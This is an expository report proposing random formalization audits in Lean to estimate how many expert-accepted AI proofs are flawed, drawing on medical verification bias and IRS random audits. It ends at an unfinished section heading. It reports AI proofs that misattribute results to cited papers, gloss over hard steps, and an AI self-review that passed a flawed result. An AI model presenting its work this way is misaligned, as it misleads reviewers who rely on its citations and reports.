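# Randomized formalization audits of AI proofs that experts have accepted

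## What the audit would do and why it has been proposed

A randomized formalization audit is a proposed way to measure how many AI-written mathematical proofs are wrong even though experts have accepted them. Auditors would draw a random sample of accepted proofs and translate all of them, including those that nobody doubts, into a language in which a computer can check every step. They would then count the proofs that turn out to be flawed. Repeating the audit for each new generation of AI models would show whether the share of accepted proofs that are wrong is rising or falling.

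### How mathematicians come to accept a proof

Mathematicians mostly write informal proofs, which are arguments in ordinary mathematical prose for human readers. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, write that such proofs are often full of gaps and tacit assumptions, and quite often contain small mistakes. Readers fill the gaps from their own background knowledge. Mathematicians accept a colleague's proof once they have analyzed it and judged it correct, but they sometimes celebrate too early. In the best-known case, described in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's last theorem to great acclaim in 1993, but a reviewer then found a significant flaw that took Wiles another year to fix.

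Nobody can personally check every result that new work depends on, which the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* calls a "trust bottleneck". Mathematicians therefore tend to rely on papers by people they know or from journals they trust. They have also used the quality of the writing as a rough guide. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA, told Live Science that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible mathematical writers too, and would emphasize the wrong things. "But AI has broken that signal," he said. Tao thinks AI is better at sounding right than at being right, so experts may accept an argument because it looks rigorous.

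Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford ran into the same difficulty as a member of the team behind First Proof, a test of AI systems on unpublished research lemmas. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, he said the first round had taught the team how hard it can be to check the results. He said some of the errors were ones that no human who knew what all the words meant would make. Experts may miss such errors because they read selectively, slowing down where a competent author might go wrong. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto gave examples in the same article: a model will cite a published result as if it were stronger than it is, or bury a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation.

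Models have improved a great deal since that first round, but later work describes the same problem. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, observes that such models rarely make surface mistakes, so a paper can read well and still contain a fundamental error that takes an expert a long time to find. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran an AI error-finding system called OSVerify on eleven OpenAI preprints and found mistakes in every one, all of which OpenAI's internal models had missed. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions survived revision. *Notes* also describes an early draft of an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 55 years. Twelve rounds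 of checking with leading AI models found no errors, but OSVerify then found one that affected three places in the argument.

The audit would look for errors in AI proofs that experts could read and did approve. Badly written proofs are a nuisance, but they are less of a danger to the record because experts are unlikely to approve what they cannot follow. For example, after OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, a senior mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) found one of them so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

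### Lean and formalization

Formalization means rewriting a statement and its proof in a language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians most often use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. A short theorem shows how formal proofs differ from ordinary ones. In prose, it might read as follows.

*For every integer r and every natural number n, (r − 1)(1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹) = rⁿ − 1. The proof is by induction on n. For n = 0 the sum is empty and both sides are 0. If the identity holds for n, then going to n + 1 adds the term rⁿ to the sum, which adds (r − 1)rⁿ = rⁿ⁺¹ − rⁿ to the left side. The left side is now rⁿ − 1 + rⁿ⁺¹ − rⁿ = rⁿ⁺¹ − 1, as required.*

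The website of Lean gives the same theorem as an example of code. With the names changed, it reads:

```lean
theorem geometric_sum (r : Int) (n : Nat) :
    (r - 1) * ((List.range n).map (r ^ ·)).sum
      = r ^ n - 1 := by
  induction n <;> grind [List.range_succ]
```

The first three lines state the theorem. `List.range n` is the list of numbers from 0 to n − 1, `map` replaces each number with the corresponding power of r, and `sum` adds the powers. The last line is the proof. `induction n` splits the problem into the same two cases as the prose version, and `grind`, an automated procedure, finds the algebra for each, using a library fact about how the list grows when n increases by one. Even here, the formal version settles points that the prose does not address. For example, when r = 0 and n = 1, the Lean identity holds only if 0⁰ equals 1, which is how Lean defines it.

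A small program called the kernel then checks every step that `grind` produced. Lean accepts a proof only after the kernel has checked it, so a fault elsewhere in the system cannot by itself let a false proof through. The kernel can have bugs too, so Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, advises also running important proofs through several independently written checkers, reasoning that two programs will seldom share a bug.

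Most formalizations build on Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems. *AI for Mathematics* (2026) puts its size in December 2025 at over 250,000 theorems and 120,000 definitions. Translating a research proof by hand is slow expert work, which until recently would have ruled out an audit of any size. Autoformalization, in which an AI system does the translating, has changed that very quickly. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude completed a long-running project to formalize Fermat's last theorem in eleven days, producing some fourteen million lines of Lean. Claude took a somewhat different route through the literature from the one the human team was following. A formal proof by a different route still establishes the theorem, but it doesn't show whether the particular written argument being audited works.

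### Proofs that arrive already checked

By late 2026 AI systems were proving major open problems, and some of the proofs came with a Lean version from the start. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion. The solution took about 88 hours to develop and 17 more to formalize and verify, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

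The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, is the extreme case. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying prose paper. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Alpöge said that a printed version would be far too long for any human to check.

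Confirming the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis took a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declares full confidence in the proof because dozens of people compiled the code without errors, two independent tools confirmed that its theorem is exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and several checkers, including the official kernel, passed the proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who kept a public log of the tests, recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

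Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the formal statement, the only part that relied on human judgment. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* sixteen months before the proof, so nobody could have shaped it to suit what Claude found. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, Litt called the result "exceedingly likely to be correct" and added that no human understands it yet. Confidence in a proof of this kind does not depend on experts reading the argument, so an audit would have no expert verdict to test.

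The audit would cover accepted prose proofs that have no formal version. There are many potential candidates. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes the October release, which covered 372 problems. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean formalization, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A sign error led to the three withdrawals, and Mint reports that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but according to Infobae he is concerned about the more than half that lack a Lean check. These posted manuscripts would enter an audit only after experts had read and approved them.

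### The procedure

In outline, the audit has seven steps.

1. The auditors list the accepted proofs of one model generation. An accepted proof is an AI-written informal proof that named or appointed experts have judged correct, at most needing minor repair. The auditors keep the exact text that the experts approved and set aside any proof that already has a formal version.
2. They draw a random sample from the list. They may first divide the list into strata, such as one field at one level of difficulty, and sample each separately.
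3. Formalizers translate every proof in the sample, following the written argument as closely as they can and recording each departure from it. An unrecorded correction, or silent repair, would hide exactly what the audit is looking for. Blinding, which means withholding the expert verdict and other clues to it, keeps that verdict from influencing the work.
4. The auditors classify each outcome. A flawed proof is one with a false conclusion, or with an error or gap that an expert could not fix routinely.
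5. Independent experts settle disputes, above all over whether a gap was routine. They also rule out misformalization, where the formal statement does not mean what the informal one means.
6. The auditors publish the rate of flawed proofs with its margin of error, and with it the number of proofs they failed to formalize.
7. They repeat the procedure, under the same rules, for the next model generation. The sample has to be large enough to give the comparison adequate power, the probability of detecting a change of a given size when the change is real.

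Classification takes the most judgment, because Lean never reports that a prose proof is wrong. When a formalizer gets stuck at a step, someone has to find out whether the step is false, the author left out a real argument, or the formalizer or the library was inadequate. The eleven OpenAI preprints are borderline cases. Each contained a confirmed mistake, but the main conclusions held after revision, and whether such a paper counts as flawed depends on how hard the repair was.

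The audit needs a separate category for unfinished attempts, because leaving them out would skew its results toward shorter and easier proofs. *LeanMarathon* (2026), an autoformalization project, tried a commercial Lean agent on two research papers. The agent failed on both after tens of hours, but the project's own system went on to formalize the target results. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) points out that longer formal proofs are more likely to break, so a collection of the proofs that survive favors short ones.

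The published figure is the error rate among accepted proofs, meaning the share that are flawed. This rate and the miss rate, which is the share of flawed proofs that experts accept, can move in opposite directions. Suppose that experts read 1,000 proofs from one model, 300 of them flawed, and accept all 700 sound proofs along with 30 flawed ones. The error rate among accepted proofs is 30/730, or about 4%, and the miss rate is 30/300, or 10%. The next model writes 1,000 proofs, only 100 of them flawed, and the experts accept all 900 sound proofs and 20 flawed ones. The error rate falls to 20/920, or about 2%, even though the experts now miss 20% of the flawed proofs. A random audit of accepted proofs estimates the error rate directly, but estimating the miss rate also requires data on the proofs that experts rejected.

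*Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) proposes instead that mathematicians who report a proof obtained from a language model should supply a formalization themselves, since such proofs are often wrong in very subtle ways. If everyone complied, few new proofs would be left for an audit to sample. But the rule would not cover proofs that experts have already accepted, and it would not show how often expert reading fails.

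### Whether anyone has carried it out

The audit is still a design. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have formalized a random sample of AI proofs that experts had accepted.

The closest precedent for such an audit is *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), a study of AI proofs of propositions from Euclid's *Elements*. An AI judge first sorted the proofs. Two of the study's authors then reviewed all 29 items flagged as errors, overturning three, and checked a random 18 of the 371 proofs in one of the classes that the judge had passed. These 18 were chosen without regard to suspicion, but the experts reread them instead of formalizing them, and the proofs had previously been accepted by the AI judge rather than by experts.

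Others have formalized or rechecked proofs without sampling at random. The *LeanMarathon* team chose its two papers, both on problems posed by Paul Erdős, because they were recent, research-level and AI-assisted. In *After the heroes* (2026), Neal McBurnett describes downloading all the Lean proofs that OpenAI supplied with its October release and checking that they were consistent. His check did not cover the results that had only prose proofs. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 statements from a leading journal. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) does recommend random sampling, but for rechecking the comparisons that people and AI agents make between formal statements and their intended meaning.

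*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) comes closest to reporting a rate. AI workers reviewed their own mathematical submissions and admitted 828 of 831. A fresh verifier later examined 206 of the admitted records and rejected 20 (about 10%). The sample included every available record for some tasks, and for the others mainly the named targets plus a dozen records taken at fixed intervals. The paper warns that the rejected fraction is not a random-sample estimate.

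## Why the proofs must be chosen at random

Auditors cannot formalize every accepted proof. Starting with the proofs that somebody doubts is a good way to find errors, but it is a poor way to estimate how many accepted proofs contain them, because the number found also depends on how well experts sense which proofs are wrong.

Suppose that experts accept 1,000 proofs from one generation of models, and that 30 of these are flawed. The experts still have doubts about 100 of the 1,000, including 10 of the flawed ones. The next generation of models writes more persuasively. Experts accept 1,000 of its proofs too, and 60 of these are flawed, but the experts have doubts about only 60 of the 1,000, including 6 of the flawed ones.

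| | First generation | Next generation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted proofs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flawed proofs among them | 30 | 60 |
| Proofs that experts doubt | 100 | 60 |
| Flawed proofs among the doubted | 10 | 6 |
| Flawed proofs among the undoubted | 20 of 900 | 54 of 940 |

Auditors who formalize only the doubted proofs can find fewer errors even when the number of flawed proofs has risen. For example, if one generation has 30 flawed proofs and a third of them arouse doubt, the auditors will find ten. If the next generation has 60 and only a tenth arouse doubt, they will find six and may well report an improvement, although the number of flawed proofs has doubled. Dividing by the number of proofs checked doesn't help if they checked 100 the first time and 60 the second, because the error rate is 10% both times. Auditors can't learn what share of flawed proofs arouse doubt by checking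 only the doubted ones.

A random sample of 200 proofs from each generation would contain about 6 flawed proofs from the first generation and 12 from the second. Chance would move both counts up or down without favoring either direction, and a larger sample would reduce its effect. The example is plausible because, if Tao is right that AI has broken the link between good writing and good mathematics, experts' doubts will match the real errors less closely than they used to.

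### Partial verification bias

Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate screening tests. A scan is easy to give to everyone, but the procedure that settles the diagnosis, such as a biopsy, is invasive, so doctors mostly order it for patients whose scan looked abnormal. Researchers who leave the unverified patients out of their calculations will overestimate the test's sensitivity (the share of sick patients it flags) and underestimate its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). The review *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* calls this partial verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a survey that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

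Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of the 55 cancers, an apparent sensitivity of 91%.

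The standard remedy, which the statisticians Begg and Greenes proposed, is to project the biopsy results in each group onto the patients in that group who had no biopsy. Two thirds of the biopsied patients with abnormal scans had cancer, which suggests about 67 cases among all 100. One in eight of the biopsied patients with normal scans had cancer, which suggests 50 cases among all 400. The corrected sensitivity is therefore 67 out of 117, or 57%. In general,

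corrected sensitivity = n₁p₁ / (n₁p₁ + n₂p₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of patients with abnormal and normal scans, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares of verified patients in each group who have the disease.

In an audit of accepted proofs, an expert's doubt corresponds to the abnormal scan and formalization to the biopsy. If auditors formalize only doubted proofs, p₂ is zero divided by zero, so the formula gives no result. Broemeling (2011), in *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias*, calls this case extreme verification bias and shows that no one can then estimate a test's true and false positive rates. In the first generation above, auditors who find 10 flawed proofs among the 100 doubted ones know only that the total number of flawed proofs is between 10 and 910. No statistical technique can narrow that range without an assumption about the unchecked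 proofs.

Auditors can estimate the total number of flawed proofs if they also check a random sample of the undoubted ones. Suppose they formalize all 100 doubted proofs and a random 90 of the other 900. They can expect to find 2 flawed proofs among the 90, which they scale up to 20 among the 900. Adding the 10 flawed proofs in the doubted group gives the true total, 30.

The auditors must also pick the 90 proofs at random, because the Begg–Greenes correction assumes that, once the test result is known, nothing else about a case affects whether it gets verified. Random selection guarantees this. Picking famous theorems, or short proofs that looked easy to formalize, would violate the assumption.

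The corrected figure can still be very unstable. If the 90 proofs happen to include one flawed proof instead of two, the auditors' estimate of the total falls from 30 to 20, and if they include three, it rises to 40. Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in their example, where the corrected sensitivity rises from 57% to 100% as the number of cancers among the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans falls from five to zero. They conclude that the standard corrections are inadequate when missed cases are rare, and auditors should expect flawed proofs to be rare among those that experts have accepted without any doubt.

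### What the audited rate leaves out

Even a perfectly random sample of accepted proofs does not reveal the miss rate, because the error rate it measures also depends on how many flawed proofs reach the experts in the first place. Bayes' rule connects these quantities. Let π be the share of all submitted proofs that are flawed, m the miss rate, and a the share of correct proofs that experts accept. Then

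error rate among accepted proofs = πm / (πm + (1 − π)a)

Suppose 40% of one generation's proofs are flawed, and experts accept 10% of the flawed proofs and 95% of the correct ones. The error rate among accepted proofs is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.57), or 6.6%. In a later generation only 10% of the proofs are flawed, but the errors are subtler, so experts accept 30% of the flawed proofs and still accept 95% of the correct ones. The error rate falls to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.855), or 3.4%.

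| Per 1,000 submitted proofs | Earlier generation | Later generation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, flawed | 40 | 30 |
| Accepted, correct | 570 | 855 |
| Rejected, flawed | 360 | 70 |
| Rejected, correct | 30 | 45 |
| Error rate among accepted proofs | 6.6% | 3.4% |
| Miss rate | 10% | 30% |

The audited error rate has halved while the miss rate has tripled. Accepted theorems are more likely to be sound than before, which helps anyone who wants to build on them, but the higher miss rate is a reason to worry about whether expert reading is still an adequate safeguard. The error rate is now low mostly because the model writes few flawed proofs. If the same experts, still missing 30% of flawed proofs, turned to a harder field where 40% of the proofs were flawed, about 17% of the proofs they accepted would be wrong.

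To separate the two, auditors also need a random sample of rejected proofs. In the later generation, experts reject 115 proofs per 1,000, and a sample of these would show that about 61%, or 70 proofs, are flawed. The audit of accepted proofs gives an estimate of 30 more flawed proofs, so experts miss 30 out of 100. The rejected sample would also show how often experts reject correct proofs, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. The estimate of the miss rate is imprecise because it depends heavily on the few flawed proofs in the accepted sample. If auditors checked 100 accepted proofs, they would put the miss rate at about 20% if they found 2 flawed, and at about 39% if they found 5.

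Auditors can still compare two panels of experts without any rejected proofs, as long as both panels read the same submissions. Auditors sample the proofs each panel accepted to estimate how many are flawed. Both panels read the same number of flawed submissions, so that number cancels out, and the ratio of the flawed proofs they accepted equals the ratio of their miss rates. Broemeling uses the same cancellation to compare two medical tests on one set of patients. This method does not work across model generations, because each generation submits different proofs and a different share of them are flawed.

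### The list to sample from

Auditors can draw a random sample only from a list, and the result applies only to the proofs on that list.

Journals offer the clearest verdicts, since referees have read a fixed text and an editor has acted on their advice. But refereeing is slow, so by the time a journal has published enough proofs from one generation of models, mathematicians may have moved on to the next. Journals also do not publish the papers they reject, so auditors could use a list of published articles to estimate the error rate but not the miss rate.

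Preprints whose authors disclose the use of AI are quicker to collect and cover far more of mathematics, but the auditors would first have to appoint experts to read them. The sample could also be biased, because authors who disclose their use of AI may be the ones who check its output most carefully. And if disclosure becomes more common between two audits, the error rate could change even if the models and the experts have not.

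Benchmark submissions are useful for an audit because the organizers keep the failures. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes the second batch of First Proof, in which experts refereed and graded four AI systems' solutions to ten research problems. Auditors could sample both the passing and the failing solutions. However, there are only ten problems, and contributors chose them from their own research. Other benchmarks would not help, such as Benchmarks in Leipzig, whose 100 research-level questions have unique answers that a grader can mark without approving a proof.

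Company announcements are the worst list to sample from when judging a model's proofs in general, because the company decides what goes on it. Jenne and colleagues argue that studying only the major breakthroughs gives an incomplete picture of what models can do and what it costs. A random sample of announced proofs would measure how careful companies are before announcing a proof, which is worth knowing but doesn't show how good the model's proofs are in general.

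The auditors also have to fix the list on a set date and keep to it. OpenAI withdrew three of its October manuscripts within a day, and a list compiled a week later would have left out exactly the papers with known errors. Leaving out proofs that already have a Lean version could also bias the list. If authors tend to formalize the results they are surest of, the remaining proofs will be worse than average, and the gap will grow as formalization spreads.

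Auditors may get the most informative list by creating it themselves. They could draw AI-written proofs at random from preprints, appoint experts to read them, and record every verdict. They would then formalize random samples of both the accepted and rejected proofs. This takes more expert time than using existing verdicts, but it yields both rates.

### A random sample of conjectures

Jenne and colleagues have already drawn a random sample of this kind, though of conjectures instead of proofs. Their dataset, OpenConjecture, collects conjectures from new mathematics preprints. The June 21, 2026 snapshot contained 3,738 conjectures, of which an AI model labeled 3,030 as open. The team removed 769 of these because their papers' primary subject was not listed as mathematics, and a stronger model then removed another 337, which left 1,924. The team then drew 200 of the remaining papers at random,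 and one conjecture at random from each.

Drawing papers first kept a few papers with many conjectures from dominating the sample. It also made a conjecture in a paper with ten of them a tenth as likely to be chosen as a paper's only conjecture. That is fine for describing a typical paper, but an estimate for a typical conjecture would have to give more weight to those from papers with many. Auditors would face the same choice with papers that contain several AI proofs. The team deliberately did not fix the number of conjectures per field, as stratified sampling would, and seven fields ended up with only one conjecture each.

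The team gave the 200 conjectures to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, then passed the unresolved ones to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and the remainder to GPT-6 Astra Pro. The models proposed resolutions for 125 conjectures, 55 by proof and 70 by counterexample. A fresh instance of the model that produced each resolution then reviewed it, and 84% passed. No experts verified the resolutions, and nobody formalized them. Jenne and colleagues warn that a model and its reviewer may share blind spots and that readers should not take these figures as rates of solved problems. The study is therefore a precedent for the audit's sampling but not for its measurement.

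It does show what a random draw would include and a list of breakthroughs would leave out. The AI reviewer classed about 60% of the counterexamples that passed review in the first two rounds as off-the-shelf, meaning that any specialist would try them early on. Some exploited a missing hypothesis. One model refuted a number theory conjecture with the trivial group, which has only one element, and another offered a graph with a single vertex as a "literal counterexample". Auditors would need a rule, written before the draw, for arguments that are valid for the statement as printed but not for what its author meant.

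The filters also let through conjectures that were no longer open. Nine of the models' proofs concerned conjectures that a later preprint had settled, and the team was surprised to find so many such cases. An AI-compiled list of accepted AI proofs would probably contain similar mistakes, such as proofs that a human wrote or that no expert had actually approved. Checking eligibility by hand would be slow for the whole list but manageable for the few hundred proofs in the sample.

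### Random audits of tax returns

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has run random audits for more than twenty years. Most of its audits target returns that look suspicious, but its National Research Program examines a stratified random sample. According to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, the program began with about 45,000 returns for tax year 2001 and took roughly 12,500 to 14,200 a year from 2006 to 2015. Budget cuts have since reduced the sample to about 4,000. The IRS uses the results to estimate unpaid tax and improper payments of tax credits, and to update the formulas that choose returns for ordinary audits.

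Some of the program's rules would suit an audit of proofs. The IRS's *Campus Compliance Operations Site* (2026), a section of the agency's manual, requires examiners to open an examination of every return in the sample, even those that look fine. The IRS's *National Research Program Overview* (2023) tells them to record every adjustment, however small, whether it favors the government or the taxpayer, and says that cases with no adjustment are just as important as cases with large ones. Likewise, sound proofs are as important to an audit as flawed ones. If 3% of accepted proofs are flawed, auditors will spend most of their effort formalizing sound ones, but they need those results to estimate the error rate.

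Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, used the program's data to test what happens without a random sample. They treated the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as a complete population, so that they knew its true average underpayment, and simulated different ways of choosing 600 returns a year. Always picking the returns with the highest predicted underpayment recovered $43.6 million, compared with $12.7 million for purely random selection. But when a model trained on those targeted audits estimated the population's average underpayment, it was off by 16.4%. Choosing 10% of the returns at random cut that error to 6.1%.

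Henderson and colleagues also tested a compromise. Their method favors suspicious returns but gives every return a known chance of selection, then weights each result by the inverse of that chance. It recovered $41.5 million, and its estimates had almost no bias, but they varied about twice as much from one simulation to the next as those from a purely random sample. Auditors of proofs could likewise follow their suspicions, as long as every proof has some chance of selection. For example, they could formalize half of the doubted proofs and a tenth of the undoubted ones, counting each flawed proof they find as two in the first group and as ten in the second. In the first generation of the opening example, they would expect to find 5 flawed proofs in the first group and 2 in the second, which gives the correct total of 5 × 2 + 2 × 10 = 30.

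Random audits also let researchers estimate what would have happened under a different selection rule. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Ordinary audits could not explain why, because they don't show what an audit would have found on the returns the IRS never selected. With nearly 72,000 random audits, the researchers could simulate other selection rules for people claiming a tax credit for low earners. They found that a rule aimed at total unpaid tax would have audited Black claimants less often than others, and traced much of the disparity to the agency's focus on wrongly claimed credits. A random audit of proofs could similarly test experts' doubts by showing which kinds of error make them suspicious and which do not.

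The yield of targeted audits, by contrast, is a poor measure of how honest taxpayers are. IRS audit revenue fell by 35% in fiscal 2025, to $6.5 billion, as the agency lost thousands of enforcement workers, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. This doesn't mean that tax evasion fell by a third. Likewise, if mathematicians report fewer errors in AI proofs, it could just as easily be because fewer people are looking as because the proofs have improved.

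In 2022, after a news outlet reported that the program's selection might not have been random, the head of the IRS and members of Congress asked for an investigation, which the agency's inspector general describes in TIGTA (2022). Auditors of proofs could prevent such suspicions by publishing the list of proofs and the selection code in advance and taking the random seed from a public source, so that anyone could repeat the draw. Speed is also a concern. The IRS published its estimate for 2014–2016 only in October 2022, and an audit of AI proofs that took six years would describe models no longer in use.

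The IRS also changed its method in tax year 2020, when it began using AI models to help draw the sample. GAO reports that in 2021 the models helped select 1,500 returns from the whole population, giving every return some chance of selection, and another 2,500 mainly because they seemed likely to produce a large change in tax. The smaller sample makes the overall estimate less certain. Auditors comparing model generations would have to avoid this kind of saving, or at least run the old and new methods side by side for one round, as the IRS did for 2019.

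Finally, random selection does not correct for errors that examiners miss. IRS examiners differ in skill, so the agency estimates what its best examiner would have found on each return and raises the totals accordingly. GAO reports that this adjustment nearly doubled the estimate of tax lost to individual underreporting in 2014–2016, from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. Officials told GAO that they could not easily test the adjustment, because they cannot audit the same taxpayer twice. Auditors of proofs can check the same proof twice, so they could give some of the sampled proofs to two independent teams and see how often one finds an error that the other missed.

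## What blind expert grading shows about missed errors

First Proof tests AI systems on unpublished research problems. The project ran three batches in 2026. Two or three experts checked each proof in the last two batches, without knowing which system had written it. These two batches are the best controlled evidence so far on how well experts judge AI proofs. Nature described the June batch as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems outside the models' training data, and formal grading by mathematicians.

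### OpenAI's withdrawn proof

In the February batch, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posed ten questions from their own research in *First Proof* and gave anyone a week to try them. Mathematicians discussed the answers informally online, but there was no formal grading. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the organizers also tried public models, which confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two held up when experts read them.

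On February 14, OpenAI published its own attempts, made by a model still in training. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that, based on expert feedback, the company believed at least six had a high chance of being correct. Mathematicians soon pointed to possible holes in one of the six. After outside criticism, OpenAI no longer considered its attempt at problem 2 likely correct.

Experts had therefore looked favorably on a proof that further reading showed to be flawed. But one in six is a poor estimate of how often this happens. OpenAI consulted the experts itself, and "a high chance of being correct" is a weaker judgment than acceptance. Critics could also choose which attempts to study, so the other five may have had less scrutiny.

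Another weakness of the February batch was that OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful, although the rules did not allow human mathematical input. *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes a statement from OpenAI acknowledging this. For the next batch, the organizers ran all the AI systems themselves.

### How the June batch worked

For *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues collected ten problems from different fields, each with an unpublished human proof of at most eight pages. They gave the problems to OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and to three harnesses built by university teams, ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus), Moonshot (UCLA) and Momus (Princeton). A harness is a program that calls a model many times and checks its work. A technical fault stopped ProofCouncil from answering problem 6, which left 39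 submissions.

The organizers recruited 30 referees, three for each problem, and assigned two or three to each submission, depending on how intricate it looked. They replaced the names of the systems with random animal names. The referees still knew that an AI had written every proof. Their reports often compare the AI's argument with the problem author's. A referee who knows the right answer can quickly reject an attempt to prove the opposite, as happened on problems 1 and 8, but experts reading a proof of a new theorem don't have that advantage.

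However, the referees had to work fast. They met at Harvard for two days, and a referee who read all four AI solutions to a problem could have 48 pages to read. Peer review of a typical proof takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

Referees gave each solution one of four grades:

- **Essentially flawless:** any complaints are about style.
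- **Minor revisions:** there are a few errors, which someone can readily correct.
- **Major revisions:** the strategy may work, but fixing the argument would take significant work.
- **Reject:** the strategy is not clearly salvageable.

Some referees asked how to distinguish minor revisions from major ones. The organizers told them that revisions were minor if they were so confident a mathematician in the field could fix the error that they would not need to review the correction. A correct and comprehensible proof could not receive a grade below minor revisions, however bad its citations were.

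An audit could use the same test to decide whether a proof is flawed. But formalizers would have to write the fixes that the referees only had to imagine, and they might find that an error that looked minor was not.

### What the referees found

The organizers' editorial board combined the referees' reports into one verdict for each submission.

| Problem | ProofCouncil | Moonshot | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus |
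|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability theory | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 2. Discrete geometry | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 3. Discrete probability | Minor | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 4. Metric geometry | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 5. Stochastic equations | Flawless | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 6. Lattice theory | None | Flawless | Flawless | Reject |
| 7. Combinatorial topology | Flawless | Minor | Flawless | Minor |
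| 8. Matroids | Reject | Major | Reject | Reject |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | Major | Reject | Major | Reject |

In total, 17 submissions passed, 5 as essentially flawless and 12 with minor revisions. Another 3 needed major revisions, and the board rejected 19.

Abouzaid and colleagues report that the AI solutions tended to cover routine steps in great detail while glossing over the hardest ones. Some appealed to "standard arguments" or cited papers that did not contain the claimed result. On problem 4, for example, all three referees noticed that ChatGPT had credited an earlier paper with essentially the theorem it had to prove, and then deduced the answer from that theorem.

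The referees also caught a subtler error in ChatGPT's solution to problem 5. The solution cited a result as if it held everywhere, which the proof needed, but the result holds only almost everywhere, meaning outside a set of measure zero. Abouzaid and colleagues comment that a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate, but all three referees recommended rejection. In the self-review experiment in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, the AI workers counted the same problem as solved, but a separate verifier rejected the result.

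### Where the referees disagreed

The board's summaries describe no case in which one referee passed a submission and another rejected it. Most of the disagreements they describe are about how serious a known flaw was. On problem 8, the referees debated whether ProofCouncil's solution needed major revisions or deserved rejection. The solution relied on a "fact" attributed to the literature, but one citation covered only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the fact was probably true but would take substantial work to prove.

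On problem 1, one referee called ProofCouncil's solution essentially flawless and another asked for minor revisions. The first referee had noticed a passage that was "at best misleading" and perhaps false, but considered it unimportant because the proof never used it.

The summaries describe no case of one referee finding an error that another missed. The closest is a false alarm on problem 2, where one referee flagged a step in Moonshot's solution as unclear. On further analysis, the step followed immediately from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks.

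This agreement is reassuring about the errors that the referees found, but it provides little evidence about the ones they missed, because two referees who overlook the same error also agree. The referees were also not fully independent, since they worked in the same building and could ask each other mathematical questions, though only for clarification.

Some of the proofs that passed were also hard to check. One referee found Moonshot's solution to problem 6 technically essentially flawless, but warned that it was "quite difficult to check line-by-line". Moonshot's solution to problem 7 used the word "admissible" throughout without defining it. The referees assumed it meant a condition from the problem statement, and judged the proof correct on that reading.

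### The October batch

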